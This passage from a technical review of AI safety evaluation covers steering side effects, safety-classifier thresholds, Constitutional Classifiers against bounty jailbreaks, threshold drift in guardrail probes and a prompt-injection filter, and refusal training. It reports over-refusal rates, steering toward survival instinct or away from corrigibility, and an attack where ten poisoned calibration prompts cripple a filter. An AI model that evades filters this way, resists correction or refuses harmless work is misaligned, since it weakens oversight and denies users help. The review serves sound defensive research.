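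SteerScope gives prompting no strength setting, so each prompt is a single point. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the theme even where it makes no sense. On the larger model, responses to this prompt expressed the theme more than responses to the written prompt but lost more relevance, so changing the wording can trade relevance for theme expression. A series of graded prompts, like the safety instructions that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, could give prompting a curve. Without one, we can't tell whether a stronger prompt would match A-PSR's concept expression with smaller side effects.

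The result also depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any steering setting dominated the written prompt. When all mixtures of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws on each model had no such setting. That share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one when a few measures carried most of the weight. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a better chance of finding a steering setting that dominates this prompt.

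Methods also rank differently on different side effects. Agreement between the rankings was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one, but rankings on refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the others. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may therefore be a poor choice for a developer worried about over-refusal.

Weak steering sometimes improved measures it wasn't aimed at. On the smaller model, some methods at low coefficients raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, above the unsteered model's. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, these gains disappeared or became losses, so they depended on the vector's direction and weren't a general effect of small disturbances. A study that tested only one strong coefficient could easily miss these gains.

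A fixed coefficient can also have different side effects on new inputs. Yang and colleagues chose coefficients on English prompts and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, HyperSteer raised concept expression by about 0.80 points in both English and the other languages, but relevance fell by 0.34 in English and 0.72 in the other languages. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English.

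SteerScope's results may not carry over to other uses of steering, because some behaviours are harder to request in a prompt than a theme is. Yang and colleagues also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. The best layers Raj found in other models were at most 70% of the way through, so using layer 20 may have put single-layer methods at a disadvantage on the smaller model.

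### Steering within a capability budget

Raj measured how far a developer can steer a model without losing more than a set amount of ability. The experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated opinion
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- survival instinct
- preference for short-term reward
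- coordination with other AI systems

Raj tried to increase and decrease each behaviour in each model, which makes 56 cases, and chose a coefficient for each case as follows:

1. Find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, using questions with two possible answers. The measure is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour.
2. At that layer, try coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, or their negatives, and measure accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).
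3. Reject any coefficient that might have lowered accuracy on any benchmark by more than the budget, judging by the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. The budgets are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.
4. Keep the remaining coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour, or 0 if no other setting is both useful and within the budget.
5. Freeze that coefficient and test it on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions.

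A setting survives if the new questions confirm both the change in behaviour and the limit on lost accuracy.

| Budget | Cases with a coefficient other than 0 | Survived | Survival rate | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The survival rates leave out cases where the procedure resulted in no steering. The last column counts these cases as failures, which makes the 1-point budget look even more restrictive. Increasing the budget from 1 point to 3 made steering usable in 31 more cases, but going from 3 points to 5 added only 3 more cases.

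Failures under the 1-point accuracy budget came mainly from lost accuracy. The change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but accuracy stayed within the budget in only 9. Across all 109 distinct settings that Raj selected, behaviour changed by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones, so steering would have looked very reliable if only behaviour had been checked.

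Some settings may have failed at the 1-point tolerance without doing real damage, because the benchmark samples were small. Suppose steering corrected 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and made another 4% wrong. Accuracy would be unchanged, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy would be more than 1 point below zero.

The budget also affects which models seem easy to steer. With a budget of 1 point, 4 of Mistral's 5 settings survived, compared with none of Llama 2's 3. But with a budget of 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival rate of the four models, with 8 of 14 settings surviving.

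### Is the direction responsible?

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's answers, so Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built from the same examples, but with the "behaviour" and "opposite" labels randomly swapped
- random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts

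The real vectors changed behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while each kind of control averaged less than half a point. In 96% of settings, the real vector beat nearly all the random vectors of equal length. The figure was 84% for random vectors of equal KL divergence and 72% for swapped labels. The effect clearly depends on the learned direction, although swapped labels sometimes did nearly as well by chance, particularly in Llama 3.1. The equal-KL comparison shows that two vectors with the same KL can have very different effects on the target behaviour, which supports the previous section's warning about using KL as a common axis.

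### Damage outside the protected tests

Settings that stayed within the 3-point budget on three benchmarks still weakened other abilities. When Raj tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve in writing, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%.

The mathematics result is imprecise for any one setting, because Raj used only 64 problems. The fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Answer length may partly explain the difference from the protected benchmarks. Steering changes every token the model writes, so errors can accumulate more over a worked solution than over a multiple-choice answer.

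Larger values of η did more damage. Across the 56 cases, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in text prediction and 0.57 with the loss in mathematics. A developer who needs an ability outside the protected set could therefore probably preserve more of it with a smaller coefficient, but would have to test that ability to know how small the coefficient should be.

### Behaviours respond in different ways

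Raj's main tests used questions with two possible answers. When the steered models wrote freely, the same procedure affected sycophancy, refusal and hallucination differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not told whether the model was steered, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. The table gives averages across the four models, using settings chosen under the 3-point budget.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
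|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and decrease as intended. Steering could make the models refuse less, but steering toward more refusal slightly lowered the refusal score. Hallucination went up whichever way Raj steered. A study that tested only the setting meant to increase hallucination would have found that it worked, and readers might then expect the opposite setting to reduce it.

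The multiple-choice results would have supported that expectation. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, steering against hallucination shifted three of the four models toward the true answer when they chose between two. A vector can apparently make a model better at choosing a true statement without making its own writing more truthful.

In free writing, Llama 3.1 also sometimes never finished its answer, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Two-choice questions can't detect this failure. It happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered the model to refuse less and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it to hallucinate more. Raj excluded these prompts from the scores above.

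These results come from 24 prompts per behaviour, and no one checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Each model was tested at only one setting in each direction. The scores show that, for some behaviours, the response doesn't simply rise with steering strength, but finding where it changes direction would require a finer sweep.

Heyman and Vandeputte ran finer sweeps on personality traits. In some of them, raising the coefficient past a certain point weakened both the trait and the coherence of the answers. Results from that range would misrepresent the method, because a lower coefficient does better on both measures.

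### Turning a sweep into one number

Researchers who sweep the coefficient often still want one score per method, and how they compute it can change the ranking. One option is to compare methods at a fixed level of quality. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and had separate judges score the trait and coherence, each from 0 to 100. For each method, they searched for coefficients that gave an average coherence close to 80, then interpolated between the nearest results above and below to estimate the trait score at exactly 80. They repeated this at the coherence that prompting had achieved, which was a stricter requirement.

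The table shows three ways of finding a steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B. All three add the vector at one layer, with the same strength at every token of the answer.

| How the vector is found | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to match the activations that a prompt causes | 73.5 | 50.5 |
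| Training to make prompted answers more likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The order of the three methods reverses between the two coherence levels. The gaps at coherence 80 are small enough to be noise, but at the stricter level the simple difference of averages trails the other two by about 16 points or more. A paper that reported only the first column would have missed that method's main weakness.

A lenient coherence level can also hide differences between strong methods. On the same model, four methods that steer at every layer scored between 95.3 and 96.8 at coherence 80, but between 65.7 and 83.9 at the coherence that prompting reached.

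Prompting has no coefficient to adjust, so it can be scored only at the coherence its answers happen to have. Heyman and Vandeputte observe that the best version of the single-layer method, S-PSR, beats prompting on two models when S-PSR is at coherence 80. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 83.3 against prompting's 71.6. But that comparison favors S-PSR, because its answers are less coherent than prompting's. At equal coherence, prompting leads by 71.6 to 60.9.

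The best version of A-PSR beat prompting at equal coherence on all three models, by 1.0, 0.7 and 12.3 points. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that no steering method dominates prompting, because they counted eleven side effects instead of one and tested themes instead of personality traits.

Another rule, called a quality gate, is to report the largest effect among settings that meet a minimum standard. Xenos and colleagues used one to evaluate contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which removes parts of the steering vector that reflect incidental features of the examples, such as their topic. For emotions and personality traits, a setting had to score at least about 85 out of 100 on both fluency and keeping to the task.

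They also moved the gate to see whether the ranking would change. CCS led on emotions at every gate up to 90. On personality traits it led at 75, 80 and 85, but at 90 it improved on the unsteered model by only 17%, compared with 25% for its rival Linear-AcT. Missing data may explain part of that reversal. On one model, Linear-AcT had no eligible setting for one of the five traits, so its average left that trait out, while CCS's included all five.

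The main AxBench comparison did not require a minimum score for fluency or relevance. Xenos and colleagues later added a minimum score, out of 2, for both. The table gives the average improvement over the unsteered model, counting only themes for which every method had a setting that met both minimums.

| Minimum fluency and relevance | CCS | Best rival | Themes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404% | 198% (Linear-AcT) | 50 |
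| 1.0 | 368% | 182% (Linear-AcT) | 50 |
| 1.4 | 193% | 128% (Linear-AcT) | 45 |
| 1.5 | 184% | 138% (Linear-AcT) | 32 |
| 1.6 | 91% | 87% (PCA) | 11 |
| 1.7 | none eligible | none eligible | 0 |

CCS ranks first in every row, but its lead falls from 206 percentage points to 4. The strictest rows are hard to interpret because they cover fewer themes. Even in the rows that cover all 50 themes, the lead depends heavily on the gate, so the ungated figure is a poor guide for a developer who needs fluent, relevant answers.

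A gate treats every setting above the minimum as equally good. The result can also depend on the spacing of the sweep. Xenos and colleagues tried strengths in steps of 0.1, so a method that just misses the gate at one step has to use the next weaker strength. Interpolating to a fixed level of quality avoids that problem. Xenos and colleagues, unlike Raj, also chose each strength using the same prompts on which they reported the results, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

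The simplest rule is to fix one calibrated coefficient per method, as FaithSteer-BENCH does. According to Yang and colleagues, the benchmark then tests whether that coefficient still controls the behaviour, preserves the model's abilities and keeps working when conditions change.

A steering method can look useless when its coefficient is fixed without calibration. Heyman and Vandeputte tested S-PSR and ordinary single-layer steering on IFEval, which measures how well models follow instructions about format and language. They set both coefficients to 1 to allow a fair comparison with an earlier method that sets its own strength. The smaller Gemma model followed 10.6% of the instructions without steering and 10.7% with ordinary steering, which left coherence essentially unchanged. S-PSR raised the rate to 54.9% and lowered coherence by about 5 points.

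Ordinary steering had almost no benefit and no side effects, as one would expect if the coefficient was too small. S-PSR may still be the better method for these instructions. But when Heyman and Vandeputte matched the same two methods for coherence on personality traits, S-PSR's lead was much smaller than 44 points: 8 to 18 points at coherence 80, and 1 to 10 points at the coherence level of prompting.

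## How should the threshold of a safety classifier be reported?

A threshold means little by itself, so a report should also give the true and false positive rates it produces, the data used to measure them, and the part of the curve around the threshold. Usually only a small part of the full curve is useful, because a large service handles so many harmless requests that it needs a false positive rate far below 1%. The area under the curve, the most common summary, hardly reflects performance in that range.

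### From scores to an ROC curve

A classifier gives each item a score s and flags the item if s is at least the threshold τ.

true positive rate = share of harmful items with s ≥ τ

false positive rate = share of harmless items with s ≥ τ

If the threshold τ is above every score, the true and false positive rates are both zero. As τ falls, each harmful item flagged raises the true positive rate and each harmless item flagged raises the false positive rate, until both reach 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It is the classifier's strength curve, with detection as the benefit and false alarms as the side effect.

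Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC). The area equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so the range from 0% to 0.05% can contribute at most 0.0005 to the area.

A classifier with a larger area under the ROC curve can still perform worse at low false positive rates. In an invented example, classifier C scores 80% of harmful items above every harmless item and ranks the rest randomly among the harmless items, which gives an area of 0.90. Classifier D scores 5% of harmless items above every harmful item and ranks everything else perfectly, which gives an area of 0.95. At any false positive rate below 5%, D catches no harmful items, while C catches at least 80%.

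Real classifiers can also have a large area under the ROC curve but weak detection at strict thresholds. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that one probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, had an area of 0.917 but caught only 40% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Researchers can show this weakness by plotting the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, or by reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

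### A million conversations

The numbers in this example are invented. A service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and can choose between two thresholds.

| False positive rate | Detection | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.38% | 95% | about 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |

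Most flags are wrong at both thresholds, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. The looser limit on false positives catches five more harmful conversations but flags about 3,300 more harmless ones, or 660 for each extra harmful one caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed conversation could lead to and on whether a flag means a refusal or only a second check. At a false positive rate of 1%, which many papers treat as strict, the service would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

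The example also shows that a flag rate differs slightly from a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags. At the first threshold, the service flags 590 conversations, or 0.059% of its traffic, and correct flags account for 0.009 percentage points of that. A company that doesn't know which of its real conversations are harmful can measure only the flag rate.

### Reasoning and strict thresholds

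Letting a model reason before it gives a verdict can improve its average accuracy but make it a worse filter. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without written reasoning on detecting unsafe text and on detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. For the safety task, they used the probability that the model gave to the verdict "Unsafe" as the score.

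The largest contrast came from Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned as a safety classifier and tested on nine datasets. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from about 77% to 80.6%. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. Accuracy was measured at the default threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe texts, or about 153,000 harmless conversations in the hypothetical service above.

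The effect was smaller in most models with no special training for the task. The table gives their averages on the safety datasets, without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.5% | 60.2% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 75.6% → 74.3% |
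| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% | 75.2% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% | 77.9% → 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 78.1% → 78.1% |

Reasoning reduced detection at the strict threshold in all five models, but by only about 2 points in two of them. At a 15% false positive rate, the difference nearly disappeared in every model except the smallest.

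Chegini and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed the model's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. The model initially gave one harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, but after reasoning it gave 99%. If more than 1% of harmless texts score that high, the threshold must be even higher to keep false positives to 1%, and most harmful texts fall below it.

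Reasoning doesn't always reduce detection at a strict threshold. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at the strict threshold with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few confident mistakes on that dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised detection there to 79.2%. On the safety datasets, Qwen2.5-32B caught 33.0% with averaging, less than it caught without reasoning.

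The detection rate also depends on the kind of score. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate on several datasets. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many items share a score and no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, stated confidence caught 10.0% of unsafe texts across the safety datasets, compared with 30.6% for the probability of the verdict.

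### Constitutional Classifiers as a series of operating points

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results for several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

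Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) first tested a prototype whose thresholds favoured robustness. One classifier checked each prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it. None submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

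Later versions refused far less, but the published figures measure different things.

| Version | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version for the same topics, 2025 | 1.74% | False positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical weapons version, 2025 | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals over an unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations |
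| Production version, January 2026 | 0.05% | Share of all queries flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

Refusals fell from 44% with the prototype to 1.74% with the improved version. The improved version also let fewer attacks through when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample from the bounty programme, so the curve itself seems to have shifted. However, the comparison favours the newer version because participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype. Sharma and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds, which moves a classifier along its curve, and expanded the rules on permitted content and the range of training examples, which can shift the curve. They did not report how much each change contributed.

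The chemical weapons version covered a narrower subject, so its 0.38 points should not be read as a further improvement on 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues chose its thresholds by trying combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs
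- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

At the chosen setting, jailbreak success on new attacks fell from 86% to below 5%, and running the classifiers took 23.7% more compute. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 conversations out of 5,000. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, which an average over all traffic mostly hides.

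Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported the next versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, since some attacks look harmless when either is read alone. They then built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the production version, the first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, and the final score combines both stages.

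They measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retrained | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
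| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals for the production version, comparing its 0.05% with the earlier 0.38. The two figures differ in subject matter, guarded model and unit, and one is an increase while the other is a total. The older design in the table is a closer comparison. Its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. Refusals rose compared with the two-stage cascade, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

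The production version needs an eighth of the compute of the two-stage cascade and had a lower vulnerability rate, but it refuses more, so it isn't better on every measure. Some of the gain in robustness could come from stricter filtering. The vulnerability counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. If the older design and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. For the production version, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

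A matched comparison on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives better evidence for a shift. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how many attacks succeeded. A combination of the probe and a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone. They chose the mixing weight on the same test data, which biases the comparison in the combination's favor, but equal weights worked almost as well.

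The older design and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused 0.073% of production queries and the other 0.038%. A report that gave only the WildChat figure would have made them look equally strict.

The cascade has a second threshold, which determines how many exchanges go to the more compute-intensive classifier and mainly trades compute against robustness. The two-stage cascade sent about 10% of traffic to that classifier, and the production version sent about 5.5%. Cunningham and colleagues published a curve for this trade-off at a fixed refusal rate. On the recorded exchanges, a cascade could be more robust than the small classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the small classifier's compute.

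Neither paper's main text has an ROC curve for a complete system, though Sharma and colleagues plot detection at fixed false positive limits as classifier size and the amount of training data vary. Readers can therefore see what each version achieved at its chosen setting, but not what it would have achieved with ten times as many refusals or a tenth as many.

### Choosing thresholds for Gemini

A limit on false positives is one way to choose a threshold. Google DeepMind instead put a price on each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each probe's threshold to minimise

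Σ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on validation dataset i and wᵢ its weight. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic gets the largest weight because attacks are very rare, and an occasional false alarm on a security question is more acceptable than one on everyday use.

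The weights determine how many more false positives are acceptable for a given increase in attacks caught. With one dataset of each kind, an extra 0.1 points of false positives on ordinary traffic is worthwhile only if it catches at least 1 more point of attacks. In the invented service, moving from a false positive rate of 0.05% to 0.38% adds 0.33 × 50 = 16.5 to the penalty for false positives and removes 5 × 5 = 25 from the penalty for missed attacks, so the threshold that flags more is better. With a weight of 1 on missed attacks, that reduction is only 5, and the threshold with the lower false positive rate is better.

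Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks. They published results for both weights, using the same weighted error to rank classifiers on test data, and the ranking changed considerably between the two.

| Classifier | Rank (weighted error), misses weighted 5 | Rank (weighted error), misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
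| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 1 (2.04%) | 8 (1.32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 2 (2.21%) | 4 (0.94%) |
| Attention probe with rolling windows, 20 heads | 7 (2.74%) | 1 (0.87%) |
| Plain attention probe | 9 (3.53%) | 3 (0.94%) |

The prompted models have no threshold, so their individual error rates stayed the same. The probes got new weights and new thresholds. For the probe that rose to first place, the false positive rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.5% to 0.11%, while the share of short attacks it missed rose from 11.4% to 17.6%. Many of the differences between the leading classifiers are within the margin of error, so their exact ranks matter less than how far some classifiers moved in the ranking.

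A single weighted error can also hide a serious failure. The plain attention probe came third under the second set of weights even though it missed 92% of attacks in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues make such failures visible by reporting the error rate on each dataset beside the weighted error.

They also varied the wording of the classification prompt for the Gemini models. Nine prompts produced different mixes of false alarms and missed attacks, which fell roughly along a straight line, and none beat the original on both. Varying the prompt's wording can therefore produce a rough strength curve for a classifier that has no threshold, as it did for the safety instructions that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested.

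### Rates computed at the wrong threshold

A published rate can be wrong even when the ROC curve is correct. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found that the rates supplied with DonkeyRail, a public filter for AI agents, were miscalculated for all 21 of its classifier configurations. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent retrieved and treats strong overlap as a sign that the agent is passing on planted instructions.

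The software should have counted how many harmless items scored at or above 0.5. When no item scored exactly 0.5, it interpolated linearly between the rates at the nearest thresholds on either side. For one simple configuration, this gave a false positive rate of 50%, while direct counting gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500).

Such a large error is possible when a classifier produces very few distinct scores. Suppose that every item scores either 0.02 or 0.98, and that 1.5% of harmless items get the higher score. The false positive rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.5% at 0.98. A straight line between these two points gives a rate of about 51% at 0.5. But no item has a score between 0.02 and 0.98, so the true rate at 0.5 is 1.5%.

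The error was usually smaller. For DonkeyRail's main classifier, which uses three measures of overlap, direct counting changed the false positive rate from 2.16% to 1.93%. Across the 21 configurations, it changed the false positive rate in 19 and the true positive rate in the other two. The area under the main classifier's curve stayed at 0.998, because the mistake was only in reading a point off the curve. Printing the counts, such as 23 out of 1,500, would have made the mistake easy to spot.

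### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate in a test may give a different one on new kinds of requests. Xiao set DonkeyRail's threshold separately for two language models so that it flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each. With the same thresholds, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other when the requests were newly worded and the documents were formatted differently. Half of the test requests asked the agent to quote or reuse text, so everyday email would probably cause fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold for the first model had also reduced the number of harmful replies it caught from 11 of 19 to one.

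Thresholds can also fail when the underlying model changes, even if the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim trained probes on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets.

In 10 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in another it fell by more than half. The worst increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.006 in any test. The table shows five of the tests, with changes in the false positive rate averaged over many random splits of the harmless prompts.

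| Update | Change in false positive rate | Detection | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of post-training | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
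| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last update is the most worrying for safety. The filter missed far more harmful prompts but also produced fewer false alarms, so users would have no reason to complain.

The area barely changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so it flags 1% of harmless items. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold flags 9% of them, and if it lowers every score by the same amount, 0.04%. Harmful scores move by that amount too, so the order and the area stay the same. In the real updates, changes in both the average and the spread of harmless scores explained most of the drift.

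These results probably overstate the risk for a typical product. Eight of the nine tests in the first group turned a base model into an instruction-following one, and a company would rarely make that change while keeping an existing filter. The second group consisted mostly of updates between instruction-following models or later stages of training, and six of its nine false positive rates stayed within a factor of two. The groups also differed in how the models received prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. False positive rates drifted less at looser thresholds. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in 5 of the 18 tests.

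Shire and Kim found a simple repair. A developer can use the updated model to rescore the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, then choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Detection did not always recover fully; for the first update in the table, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair.

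The stored prompts also need protection, because with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the repaired filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

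## How much safety training is enough, and what does more of it cost?

In recent sweeps on small and mid-sized models, training on a few hundred to about a thousand examples of refused requests removed most unsafe answers, and further examples of the same kind added little safety. With these extra examples, over-refusal hardly changed in some sweeps and rose steeply in others, depending on how the refusals were worded and what else was in the training data.

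### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training is usually ordinary fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs with general questions and answers, and train the model to predict the answers word by word. If s is the share of safety examples, the average loss is

L = (1 − s) · L_general + s · L_safety

Developers can adjust the number of safety examples, their share of the training mix, the number of passes over the data (epochs), and an extra weight on the safety loss. Multiplying L_safety by k gives the same balance as raising the safety share from s to ks/(ks + 1 − s), so a 5% share with a weight of 4 is equivalent to a 17% share. But extra weight adds no new examples, so the model is more likely to memorise the ones it has.

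Much of this work goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023). According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026), that paper found that training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) cites the same paper as showing that over-refusal increased with more than 2,000 safety examples.

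Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on three newer models, using 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest more than 75%, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two refusal rates rose together during training.

Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to others. If the model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to a change in its weights. Harmful prompts have high similarity to one another, so learning a few refusals generalises to many requests. Harmless prompts with alarming words are also similar to harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning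 left this similarity almost unchanged, so more of it kept raising refusal rates for both kinds of prompt. The model even had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms in the early and middle stages of training.

### More safety examples

Li and colleagues varied the number of safety examples used to train a Llama 3.1 8B model from 600 to 1,800. The model could already follow instructions but had no prior safety training. They tested each version on 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. Most of the over-refusal had therefore appeared by 600 examples, and researchers who started there could conclude that adding safety data does not increase over-refusal.

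They also compared training on random samples of two public datasets with training on the full sets. TRIDENT-Edge contains only harmful prompts with safe responses, whereas WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The table gives averages over several public benchmarks. Every run made two passes over its data, so runs on the larger sets also had many more training steps.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
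|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 examples | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
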